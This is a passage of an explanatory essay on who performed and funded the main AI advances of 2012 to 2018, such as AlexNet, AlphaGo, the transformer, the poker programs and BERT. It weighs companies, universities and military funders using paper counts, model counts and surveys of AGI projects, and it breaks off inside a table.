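# Who drove frontier AI research in 2017: companies and universities, or militaries and governments?

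## What was claimed in 2017, and what would make it true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved quickly in the 2010s, and people in government began to ask where the improvement was coming from. Nuclear technology and satellite navigation had come out of government programmes, but AI seemed to be coming from somewhere else. In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study from Harvard University's Belfer Center: "Most AI research advances are occurring in the private sector and academia." They added that private funding for AI "dwarfs that of the United States Government".

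The study began with a request from an official in that government, Jason Matheny. He was then director of IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. In October 2016 the Obama White House had published reports on AI that dealt mainly with research, jobs and the economy. Officials had discussed a further report on AI and national security, then postponed it. One of the study's authors later recalled on the podcast Practical AI that Matheny preferred not to wait and asked him to make a first attempt at the missing report as an outsider. Accounts from the time fit this. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) reports that Allen mentioned the White House discussions in a public question session that summer. *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017),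 by the journalist Tom Simonite, also traces the study to a request from IARPA.

The study's origin matters somewhat because IARPA, which asked for it, depends on public research money, and one of the study's 11 recommendations was more money for AI research at IARPA and three other US agencies. A finding that private spending dwarfed public spending therefore suited IARPA. This does not make the finding wrong, and writers elsewhere soon reached similar conclusions. In November 2017, Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* examined projects aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and found that "most projects are either academic or corporate". In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*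 that "civilian companies are leading AI development", with the Department of Defense adapting the companies' tools afterwards.

These three statements are about different things, so they could all be true, or one could be true and another false. Allen and Chan wrote about research advances. Baum counted projects, and a project can run for ten years without producing an advance. The congressional analysts wrote about development, which includes turning a known method into a product, and they named companies but not universities.

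"Frontier AI" here means the most capable or influential AI work of its time. The phrase became common only after 2017, so deciding what counted as frontier AI that year is a retrospective judgement. The term is also narrower than the wording of Harvard's Belfer Center study, because most advances in any field are small, and the organisations that make them may not be the ones that make the few important ones. "Transformative" describes effects. In the Belfer Center study, a transformative national security technology is one on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers or biotechnology, each of which changed the strategy, organisation, priorities and resources of the US national security community. Allen and Chan were forecasting that future progress could put AI in that class, not describing the systems of 2017. Other writers use "transformative" for an economic change on the scale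 of the industrial revolution, which Allen and Chan also considered possible. A program that beats every human player at a board game can be at the frontier without being transformative in either sense.

### Deep learning and the years 2012 to 2018

Most of this progress came from machine learning, especially deep learning. Many older AI programs followed rules that people wrote by hand, in the form "if this, then do that". In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that the computer uses to work out its own rules from examples. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

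A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Every later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer gives an answer, for instance the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights w and the constants b start out more or less random, so the first answers are worthless. Training consists of correcting them. For each example with a known answer, the computer measures the error, L, then works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

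w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After many such steps, a network trained on enough examples can often classify photographs it was not trained on.

The recipe needs a model, data to learn from, and computing power (or "compute"). Matheny told a Harvard audience in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the basic techniques were about 25 years old and had not changed much. He credited the recent gains mainly to labelled data and computing, roughly equally. He acknowledged that some newer algorithms were fundamental, and he expected his summary to irritate computer scientists. The milestone he cited was ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs on which research teams tested their image classifiers.

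The usual starting point for the period is 2012, when a deep network won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Dates given at the time agree fairly well. Allen and Chan, writing in mid-2017, described five years of unexpectedly fast progress, and Matheny spoke of about six. Congressional Research Service analysts placed the surge of interest a little earlier, around 2010, when large data sets, better methods and faster processors came together. The period ends in 2018 for convenience, so that it includes the research under way while these people were writing.

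But if Matheny was right that the algorithms were decades old, a tally that begins in 2012 leaves out whoever paid for them. It gives more credit to the organisations that had large data sets and large numbers of processors in the 2010s, many of which were companies.

### Performers, funders and users

Suppose a team at a public university finds a better way to recognise speech against background noise. A defence agency funds the work with a three-year grant. The team publishes its method, and a telephone company builds it into its handsets, some of which it sells to the army.

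The university is the performer, because its staff did the research. The defence agency is the funder, and the company, its customers and the army are users. An analyst could correctly classify this advance as academic based on the authors' employers, as military based on the funding, or as private based on what is on sale.

IARPA is a real example of the split between funding research and doing it. Matheny told Eaves (2017) that the agency picks specific problems and signs up university laboratories, companies and other institutions to work on them. He told the Belfer Center audience that it funded research at more than 500 places and had no researchers of its own. An advance that IARPA pays for will therefore appear in a list of performers under a university, company or national laboratory, not under IARPA. Similarly, most of the few projects with military connections in Baum's survey were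 US academic groups with military funding, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary. The survey counts any identifiable link as a military connection, even a grant for basic research, so the term does not mean that anyone in the group was building a weapon.

Funders sometimes steer the research they pay for. Matheny gave the example of speech recognition and translation. Large internet companies concentrated on languages with many consumers, but intelligence agencies needed all the others as well, so IARPA ran programmes for those. In such cases, the funder changes what researchers work on. Other grants let researchers choose the problem, and the funder has little say over the result. People often use the word "drove" for this history, but it can cover both kinds of funding.

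Use is the easiest role to confuse with the others because so much AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Congressional Research Service analysts pointed out that people can train image recognition algorithms to find cats in online videos or terrorist activity in drone footage. A military can use such an algorithm without having funded its development, and may buy it from a company that did not invent it.

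### Two claims in one

"The private sector and academia" combines two groups, and the state is deeply involved in the second. Many universities are public institutions, including the University of California and the University of Toronto, and private ones such as Stanford also depend on government grants for much of their research. Allen and Chan plainly knew this. Their Belfer Center study recommended more money for basic research at IARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), all of which pay universities to do research.

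The usual categories hide the overlap between academic and government research. In its follow-up to Baum's survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) sorted projects into academic ones (mainly at universities), corporate ones, and a remainder that included government, nonprofit, and unaffiliated projects. That is a reasonable way to record where people work, but a publicly funded laboratory at a public university counts as academic. A reader who takes "government" to mean everything the state supports will therefore greatly underestimate how much it supported.

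The 2017 claim that most advances occur in the private sector and academia fits two quite different histories. In one, companies made most of the important advances with their own money, and the state was marginal. In the other, the state was central because university researchers made most of the advances on public grants, and companies then scaled up the results.

The congressional version, in which companies alone lead, rules out more and is easier to refute. The Congressional Research Service report itself includes a case that counts against it. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that beat four human players over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, a poker game in which players must bluff and hide information. One expert doubted that companies had much incentive to build this kind of AI, since most of their products are used in less contested situations, and the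 analysts concluded that the Department of Defense might have to rely on universities or its own laboratories for it. One case is not enough to refute a claim about who leads, but it suggests that the answer may vary with the kind of AI.

### What evidence would settle it

To test the version of the claim about who did the research, someone must list the main advances by a stated rule before looking at who employed the authors. The claim holds if nearly all the authors worked at companies and universities, and fails if government and military laboratories account for a large share. "Most" allows exceptions, so one striking result from a government laboratory would not refute the claim. The answer can depend on whether influential advances count for more than others, and on how to classify a professor who also works for a company. Testing the companies-only version also requires separating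 company authors from university authors and reporting joint papers on their own.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Baum used only openly published information, so the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treats his total as a lower bound. A classified system ahead of anything in the open literature would count against the claim, but there would be no published paper about it. Military purchases provide an indirect check, since a service with better systems of its own has little reason to buy commercial ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Pentagon team was fielding a commercially acquired prototype in combat by December 2017. This makes a large secret lead in that kind of system less likely, but doesn't rule one out in other kinds.

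The version of the claim about funders needs different evidence from the comparison that Allen and Chan offered. Total private spending on AI may well have been far larger than total US government spending. Congressional Research Service analysts cite an estimate that US technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, against just over $600 million of unclassified AI spending by the Department of Defense. But a company's AI budget can go on products, marketing or acquisitions, none of which necessarily funds a research advance. The defence figure leaves out civilian agencies and classified work, and the analysts warn that organisations define AI differently.

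The papers' funding statements and the records of the agencies that awarded grants are better evidence. The funder version of the claim is true if companies paid for most of the main advances and false if most of them relied on government grants, regardless of the totals. Many cases are probably mixed. For example, a grant may have paid a student's stipend while a company supplied the processors. Classifying such a case requires judging whether the work would have happened without the grant, and a paper's acknowledgments seldom help with that.

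Readers may infer from Allen and Chan's claim that a technology from companies and universities is a civilian matter. That inference was already unsafe in April 2018, when Congressional Research Service analysts reported that AI was playing a role in operations in Iraq and Syria. Contracts and deployment records are the best way to check it, but evidence about who uses AI has no bearing on the claim as Allen and Chan worded it.

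The Belfer Center study's sentence about advances mentions no country, while its sentence about money compares private funding only with US government funding. Evidence from American companies, universities and agencies can confirm the claim about money. It can confirm the claim about advances only if the main advances were American, or if research in other countries followed the same pattern.

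## Who made the main advances of 2012 to 2018, and who paid for them?

A project counts here as a main advance if it either beat the previous best result in a well-known challenge by a wide margin or introduced a method that many later systems adopted. The 11 projects below qualify. Some impressed people immediately but have had less influence since, while others attracted little notice at first and later proved very important.

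Papers show where the authors worked and often what hardware they used, but funding is harder to trace. University researchers usually thank their grant funders. Company researchers seldom name a funder, because their employer pays.

### Recognising and generating images

At the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture so that the same weights can detect an edge or a patch of fur anywhere in it. The right label was missing from AlexNet's top five for 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), video-game chips that suit neural networks because they do many multiplications at once. Google bought the three men's start-up a few months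 after the contest.

AlexNet sorted existing pictures. Two years later, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, found a new way to make pictures, by training two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, looks at an image x and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

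V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

The discriminator's weights move to make V larger, and the generator's move to make it smaller. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where the two p terms are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two probabilities are equal and D is ½ for every image, so the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V, with the discriminator at its best, reaches its minimum at that point and nowhere else.

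The method in "Generative Adversarial Nets" scored best of four on handwritten digits and second of four on faces, and the paper claimed only that its images were at least competitive with those of the better existing models. All eight researchers worked at the Université de Montréal, two of them as visitors. They acknowledged money from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, and from Canada Research Chairs, a federal programme that pays for professorships. Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, which run shared machines for academics, supplied the computing. Goodfellow also had a Google fellowship. They named no military funder.

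The third image advance came from a company. By 2015 researchers knew that extra layers could make a network more accurate, but past a certain depth accuracy fell, even on the training photographs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one of 18 (28.5% against 27.9%). This was odd, because the additional layers could in principle copy their input forward and leave the result unchanged. Their solution, ResNet, adds a shortcut around every few layers:

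output = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the layers and F(x) is what they compute. If the layers aren't useful, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which seems to be easier than learning to copy x. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, and networks of up to 152 layers had even lower errors. A combination of six such networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57% on the five-guess measure.

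"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" lists Microsoft Research as the affiliation of all four authors and names no outside funder. But two of them had e-mail addresses beginning with "v-", which Microsoft gives to interns and contractors, and both were doctoral students at Chinese universities. A paper that lists only a company can therefore include work by people who are still university students. Kaiming He and his colleagues did not say what hardware they used for ImageNet, but they chose a design that needed less computation for their deepest networks, to limit training time.

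### Go and poker

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so its search could ignore most of the alternatives. The networks learned first from records of human games, then from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won by 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee.

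Everyone who wrote the AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero papers worked for DeepMind or Google. Training AlphaGo's networks took about four weeks on 50 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero needed 64 GPUs to update its network, and more processors to play the practice games. Few university groups had that much hardware to devote to a single game.

Poker presents a different problem, because players cannot see each other's cards. In chess or Go, a program can analyse the current position without knowing how the players reached it. In poker, the right move depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the program has to judge from the opponent's bets so far. Those bets depend on what the opponent thinks the program holds. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explained in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the best strategy for one part of the game may depend on parts that play never reaches.

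Two university teams beat professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em within weeks of each other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that works out a new strategy every time it has to act. The program tracks the hands it might plausibly hold and how much each possible opposing hand would be worth to the opponent. It then looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. Limiting how far it looks ahead and which bets it considers cuts the game from more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to about 10⁷ at each turn, which a single GPU can handle in under five seconds.

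In late 2016, 33 professional poker players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against the program DeepStack. Adjusted for luck, DeepStack won an average of 486 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and probably beat the eleventh.

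Most of the researchers were at the University of Alberta, with others at Charles University and the Czech Technical University in Prague. The two lead authors were on leave from IBM in Prague. IBM, the provincial body Alberta Innovates, Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and Charles University funded the work, and the researchers named no military funder. To create practice problems for the neural network, they used more than 175 core-years of computing on a public cluster in Quebec, or about ten days on 6,144 processor cores, plus half a GPU-year for a second set.

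Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that the Congressional Research Service used as an example, has three parts. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, it first solves a simplified version of the game to produce a "blueprint" that is detailed for the early rounds of betting and approximate for the later ones. When a hand reaches the later rounds, Libratus solves a more detailed version of what remains, consistent with the blueprint for the whole game. The third part repairs weaknesses between sessions. The program found these weaknesses using its opponents' play during the competition, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017). Libratus won its match in January 2017.

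Libratus received US Army money. In 2017 Tuomas Sandholm, who led the work, acknowledged National Science Foundation grant IIS-1617590 and award W911NF-17-1-0082 from the Army Research Office, which funds basic research, mostly at universities. He also acknowledged computing time at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Libratus used the center's Bridges computer to prepare its strategy and to play. The "17" in the Army's award number stands for the fiscal year that began in October 2016, so the award cannot have paid for research in earlier years, though other grants may have. Sandholm's group was working on poker before then, and its earlier program Claudico lost to professional players in 2015.

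DeepStack is the nearest thing to a control case for whether the Army's money made the difference. Moravčík and colleagues noted that the two teams independently developed similar methods, except that Libratus re-solves the game only in its later stages and DeepStack does so at every decision. The comparison isn't perfect, because Libratus faced stronger opponents over a much longer match. Still, DeepStack's team named no military funder and achieved roughly the same result at about the same time, which suggests that this advance did not depend on military money. Public money was necessary, because both teams had government grants and used publicly run computers.

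Sandholm listed military applications among the possible uses, along with negotiation, cybersecurity, pricing and medical treatment planning. The first user was a company, Strategic Machine. Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* reported that Sandholm had founded the firm and that it had an exclusive licence to Carnegie Mellon's technology.

### Language and human feedback

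Until 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so adding processors speeds up training less than it might. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, processes all the words of its input together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with the key of every word, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values:

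Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and the softmax function produces the weights. In a sentence with the word "its", for example, a large weight can link "its" to the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each query and key, keeps the scores from growing so large that almost all the weight falls on one word and training stalls. Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, and Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence.

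On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 points, more than two points above the best earlier system, which combined several models. The authors estimated that training it took about an eighth as much computation as training Google's best earlier combination. The larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Six of the eight authors gave a Google affiliation. A seventh, Aidan Gomez, gave the University of Toronto but did the work at Google Brain, one of the company's research groups. The eighth had also done his part at Google. They acknowledged no outside funder.

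In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published a way to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Here a person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning rewards, so that

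P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. The program then trains on the predicted rewards, while people go on comparing new clips. With 700 comparisons, it came close to the results of training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Another 900, collected in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Results on Atari video games were less even, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of one of them.

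"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) acknowledges support only from OpenAI and DeepMind, and all its authors worked at one or the other, except one who gave no employer. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by private donations, so it was part of the private sector but not a company. Each Atari run took about a day on one GPU, which Christiano and colleagues priced at about $25. The human comparisons cost more, about $36 at the US minimum wage.

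GPT and BERT, both from 2018, are transformers that learn about language in general before they learn a particular task. OpenAI's GPT first learned to predict the next word in several thousand books, then used a much smaller set of labelled examples to learn to answer questions or classify sentences. Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words, using the words on both sides of each gap. GPT trained for about a month on eight GPUs. The larger version of BERT trained for four days on 64 of Google's neural-network chips.

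### Who did the work, and with whose money

In the last column of the table, "none named" means the paper lists no military funder. "None known" is weaker and means only that no military grant has come to light.

| Advance | Authors' employers | Funders | Training compute | Military money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | Not established | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days | None known |
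| Generative adversarial networks (2014) | Université de Montréal | CIFAR, Canada Research Chairs, Google fellowship | Public machines, amount not given | None named |
| ResNet (2015) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not given for ImageNet | None named |
| AlphaGo (2016) | DeepMind, Google | The employers | 50 GPUs, about 4 weeks | None known |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | DeepMind | The employer | 64 GPUs, 3 days, plus processors for self-play | None known |
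| Transformer (2017) | Google | Google | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | None named |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI, DeepMind | The employers | 1 GPU, about a day per Atari run | None named |
| DeepStack (2017) | University of Alberta, two Prague universities | IBM, Alberta Innovates, Canada's research council, Charles University | Over 175 core-years, plus half a GPU-year | None named |
| Libratus (2017) | Carnegie Mellon University | National Science Foundation, Army Research Office | Bridges supercomputer, amount not given | Yes, US Army |
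| GPT (2018) | OpenAI | OpenAI | 8 GPUs, about a month | None known |
| BERT (2018) | Google | Google | 64 Google chips, 4 days | None known |

The second column lists no government or military laboratories, so on this sample Allen and Chan were right about who did the research. There is weaker support for their narrower claim that companies led. Companies and OpenAI made seven of the 11 advances, and universities made the other four, including the one that started the period.

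At least three of the four university projects had government grants, and those three also ran on publicly provided computers. Companies helped pay for two of them, through a Google fellowship and an IBM grant. One project received military money. This counts only direct funding and leaves out the grants that supported the underlying ideas decades earlier.

The compute column only partly supports the idea that companies led because only they could afford the hardware. That explanation fits the Go programs but not the transformer, which was trained on eight GPUs in half a week. Many university laboratories could have found that much hardware. A single training run understates the resources the project needed, because Vaswani and colleagues tested a great many variants before they settled on a design, and they had experienced engineers rewriting the code as they went. Google's advantage in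 2017 may have come more from its ability to put eight capable people on one idea and let them run as many trials as they needed than from the size of its largest computer.

### An air combat program

The table omits one of the milestones on Allen and Chan's list. In 2016 a program called ALPHA repeatedly beat Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, in a flight simulator. Psibernetix, a small company founded by a University of Cincinnati graduate, developed ALPHA with support from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

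ALPHA therefore counts as private-sector research funded by the military. Adding it to the list would mean that military money supported two of 12 advances instead of one of 11, but the claim about who did the research would still hold.

Whether ALPHA belongs on the list depends on whether the list should record what impressed people at the time or what proved influential. In 2016, a program that could beat an experienced fighter pilot looked like a milestone, particularly to people writing about national security. But ALPHA did not use deep learning. It used "if this, then that" rules that allow for degrees of truth, and an evolutionary search found the best combinations of them. Few leading systems have adopted this approach since, which is why later histories of AI rarely mention it.

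### What people picked in 2017

The same choice affects everything else on the list. For Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, journalists asked nine people in the field for the year's most important AI story. None of them used the word "transformer". Hinton came closest. He thought that 2017 had produced no breakthrough as spectacular as AlphaGo, but he listed three impressive advances. The second was machine translation that uses attention instead of recurrence and convolutions, which is the transformer. Axios added his answer after publishing the article. Been Kim worked at Google Brain, as did much of the transformer team, but she chose the growing interest in explaining what AI models do.

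Andrew Ng and Andrew Moore chose Libratus. Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, said it took much more innovation than AlphaGo. Moore was the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, so he was praising his own school's work. Hinton had a similar stake in his choices, since he worked part-time for Google and all three came from Google or DeepMind.

Others at the time also passed over the transformer. In *A Good Year for Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy (2018) called AlphaGo Zero the year's most important breakthrough. The organisers of NIPS, then the field's leading machine learning conference, accepted the transformer paper in 2017 but gave a Best Paper award to Brown and Sandholm's poker paper, which was university research with Army funding. The award is probably better evidence of expert opinion than nine answers to a journalist.

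The transformer looks like the obvious choice now because of what companies did with it. OpenAI and Google built GPT and BERT on it within 18 months, and then they and others spent far larger sums on bigger versions. The method for learning from human preferences had a similar history. In 2017 researchers used it to train simulated robots and programs that played old video games, and nobody in the Axios survey mentioned it. It became famous after OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Both ideas were good, but their importance became clear only after somebody paid to scale them up, and mostly companies had the money to do that. A list drawn up today would leave out any equally clever idea that nobody scaled.

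This bias favours ideas that improve with more data and computing, including some from universities, such as AlexNet and generative adversarial networks, both of which companies took up. It works against ideas such as those in Libratus, which had less to offer a company that sells advertising or translation. A strict version of the hindsight list might drop both poker programs, since today's leading language models draw little on them. That would leave nine advances, two of them from universities and none with known military money, so the small military share in the table depends entirely on including the poker programs.

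Counting only the advances people singled out at the time gives a split close to the one in the table. The Axios answers and Reddy's article together name six technical advances from 2017. Google and DeepMind made four of them: AlphaGo Zero, its chess-playing successor AlphaZero, the transformer, and a method that uses neural networks to design other neural networks. Universities made the other two, Libratus and a Stanford program that detects irregular heartbeats. Government laboratories again made none.

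The result reverses if we count people instead of advances. Four of the nine people in the Axios survey named a particular technical advance, and three of those four chose university work. The only project that more than one of them picked had Army funding. Four people are far too few to measure the field's opinion, and Moore's vote should count for less. But anyone who asked around in December 2017 could easily have concluded that universities were still producing the most inventive work, and that at least some of it had military support.

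If "frontier" includes influence, hindsight is still the better way to judge what was at the frontier, because influence takes years to appear. But we can't rely on it to judge what Allen and Chan could have known. The transformer paper came out a month before their study, and little in it suggested that it would matter more than AlphaGo. Reddy even expected AlphaGo Zero to spread research beyond a handful of large companies, because a program that creates its own practice games doesn't need their data. Such a program still needs a great many processors, though, which the large companies also had.

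## What do counts of papers, models and projects show?

In a list of only 11 advances, the conclusion about military funding can depend on two poker programs. Counts of papers, models or projects cover much more research, so each item affects the result less. Their weakness is that they weight every item equally. A count of the hundreds of papers that NIPS accepted in 2017 gives the transformer paper the same weight as papers that hardly anyone has read since.

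The choice of what to count also affects the answer. A student with an ordinary computer can write a paper, but training one of the world's largest models takes a lot of hardware, and a research project may go on for years without producing either. Most of the available counts sort research by the authors' employers, so they indicate who did the research, not who funded it. The exceptions are two surveys of AGI projects, which also looked for military connections.

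### Papers

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. At the leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Other reasonable definitions of an industry paper give much the same result. Steady growth would put the share at about 36% in 2017, or a little lower if growth sped up over time. Most papers at these conferences in 2017 therefore almost certainly had no author from a company.

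This way of counting favors companies, because a paper with five university authors and one company author counts as an industry paper. It also doesn't separate universities from government laboratories, so the 62% of papers without an industry author in 2020 could include work from both.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, did separate them. They downloaded 1.84 million papers, dated up to August 2020, from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. To pick out the AI papers, they started with just under 89,000 filed in four AI and machine learning categories. They then searched the other categories for papers that used the typical vocabulary of those four unusually often. This second step catches, for example, a paper that applies machine learning to medical scans but was filed elsewhere.

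Next, Klinger and colleagues looked up the authors' institutions in a Microsoft database of academic papers, and the type of each institution in a public register of research organisations. The Microsoft database listed DeepMind's papers under Google, and the register left out OpenAI, so they collected lists of papers from DeepMind's and OpenAI's websites.

Universities were the most active institutions in AI, measured by participations in papers. If a university and a company write a paper together, each has one participation. Companies accounted for about 10% of participations, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. Their share of papers can be higher than their share of participations. For example, if universities write 70 papers alone and 30 jointly with a company, the company share is 30% of papers but only 30 of 130 participations, or 23%.

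That difference in method explains part of the gap between 10% on arXiv and 38% at the leading conferences. The rest is probably because large technology companies are particularly active at the leading conferences. Those conferences select papers by peer review, while arXiv only requires a paper to meet a minimum standard.

In the same data, the 15 most active companies, led by Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Facebook, took part in about 25% of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, down from almost 60% in the mid-2000s. The drop doesn't mean that companies were retreating, because arXiv had so few AI papers in the mid-2000s that a handful of corporate laboratories could account for most of them. The share fell again, to almost 20%, in the first months of 2020, because everybody else was posting more.

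Government institutions had a smaller share of participations in AI than in arXiv as a whole, as did nonprofits and research facilities, which the register lists separately. Klinger and colleagues found that government institutions had played a larger part in AI before 2010, though there were few papers then. The comparison with arXiv as a whole probably makes the government share of AI look especially low, because arXiv began as a site for physicists and government laboratories employ many of them. Even so, the result fits Allen and Chan's claim about who did the research, at least for published research.

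Classified results do not appear on arXiv. Companies may also withhold results, and Klinger and colleagues expected the missing work to be mostly applied. They also lacked data on the institutions behind many early papers and some papers from less well-known organisations. The register counts public universities as educational institutions, so state-funded research there does not add to the government share.

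Companies and universities also tended to work on different subjects. Klinger and colleagues used a statistical method to group words that often appear together in the papers' abstracts into topics, then compared how common each topic was in papers with and without a company author. Companies wrote relatively more about language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and how to run neural networks on graphics processors. Papers without a company author were more often about medical imaging, health care, law and ethics, or older methods that do not use deep learning.

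An average across all of AI therefore understates the companies' part in deep learning, where most of the main advances of 2012 to 2018 happened. Papers involving companies also tended to be more influential, which an unweighted count doesn't reflect. But Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, like Google and Microsoft, covered some of the narrowest ranges of topics in the data. The leading universities may have been concentrating on the same topics as the companies, though a narrow range alone doesn't prove that, and the margins of error were wide.

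### Large models and record scores

Industry's role looks much bigger in counts of models. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. More parameters generally require more computation, so size is also a rough guide to how much computing power went into a model.

Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 (about three of 30) and 96% in 2021 (about 29 of 30). These percentages are three-year averages based on the ten largest models of each year. Industry's share of papers at the leading conferences less than doubled between 2000 and 2020.

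The year 2017 falls in the middle of this change, and averaging over three years makes it hard to say exactly when industry moved ahead. Size was a less reliable guide to importance in 2017 than it became later. The transformer beat the best earlier translation systems while using less computation, so ranking models by size would not have shown that it was the most important of the year.

Record scores on benchmarks avoid this problem, because a system of any size can set one. A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers compare their systems, such as the ImageNet photographs. Across 20 benchmarks, in areas that included image recognition, translation, robotics and common-sense reasoning, industry held the record 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time in the early 2020s.

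Both figures include records that companies set together with universities, so universities working without companies held the records about 38% of the time before 2017 and 9% in the early 2020s. On one benchmark for sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), universities led 77% of the time until 2017. From 2020 on, every record-holding system came from industry or a collaboration with it.

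Each record is weighted by how long it stood, so one that stood for a year counts 12 times as much as one that stood for a month. A record might last because the result was outstanding or because researchers lost interest in the test. Most of the tasks also had obvious commercial uses, which probably attracted companies.

These figures sort record-holders into industry, academia and collaborations between the two, with no separate class for government laboratories. They can show that companies overtook universities, but not that governments were absent. Klinger and colleagues' data are more useful for the question about governments.

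### Projects that aimed at general intelligence

Baum's 2017 survey instead counted research projects, regardless of what they had produced, and aimed to include every active project that was trying to build AGI. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the search covered 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and many web searches. The search found 45 projects in 30 countries.

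An AGI project is not necessarily a frontier AI project. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine individually, and including them all would have overwhelmed the other entries. The survey excludes Google Brain, where much of the transformer team worked, because that group concentrated on AI for particular tasks. It includes DeepMind and OpenAI because both said they were pursuing AGI.

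Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked for 2017 projects that the first survey had missed. They counted a project as active in 2017 if it had shown any public activity between 2015 and 2017, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website, even if the activity did not show progress on AGI. They used the earlier search methods and added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a code-sharing website) and suggestions from readers. They found 25 more projects, which brought the 2017 total to 70.

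The table gives both versions of the 2017 figures, along with those for 2020. All three columns use the 2020 rules for classifying institutions. The columns add up to more than their totals because a few projects belong to two types.

| Type of institution | Active in 2017, first survey | Active in 2017, after the new search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
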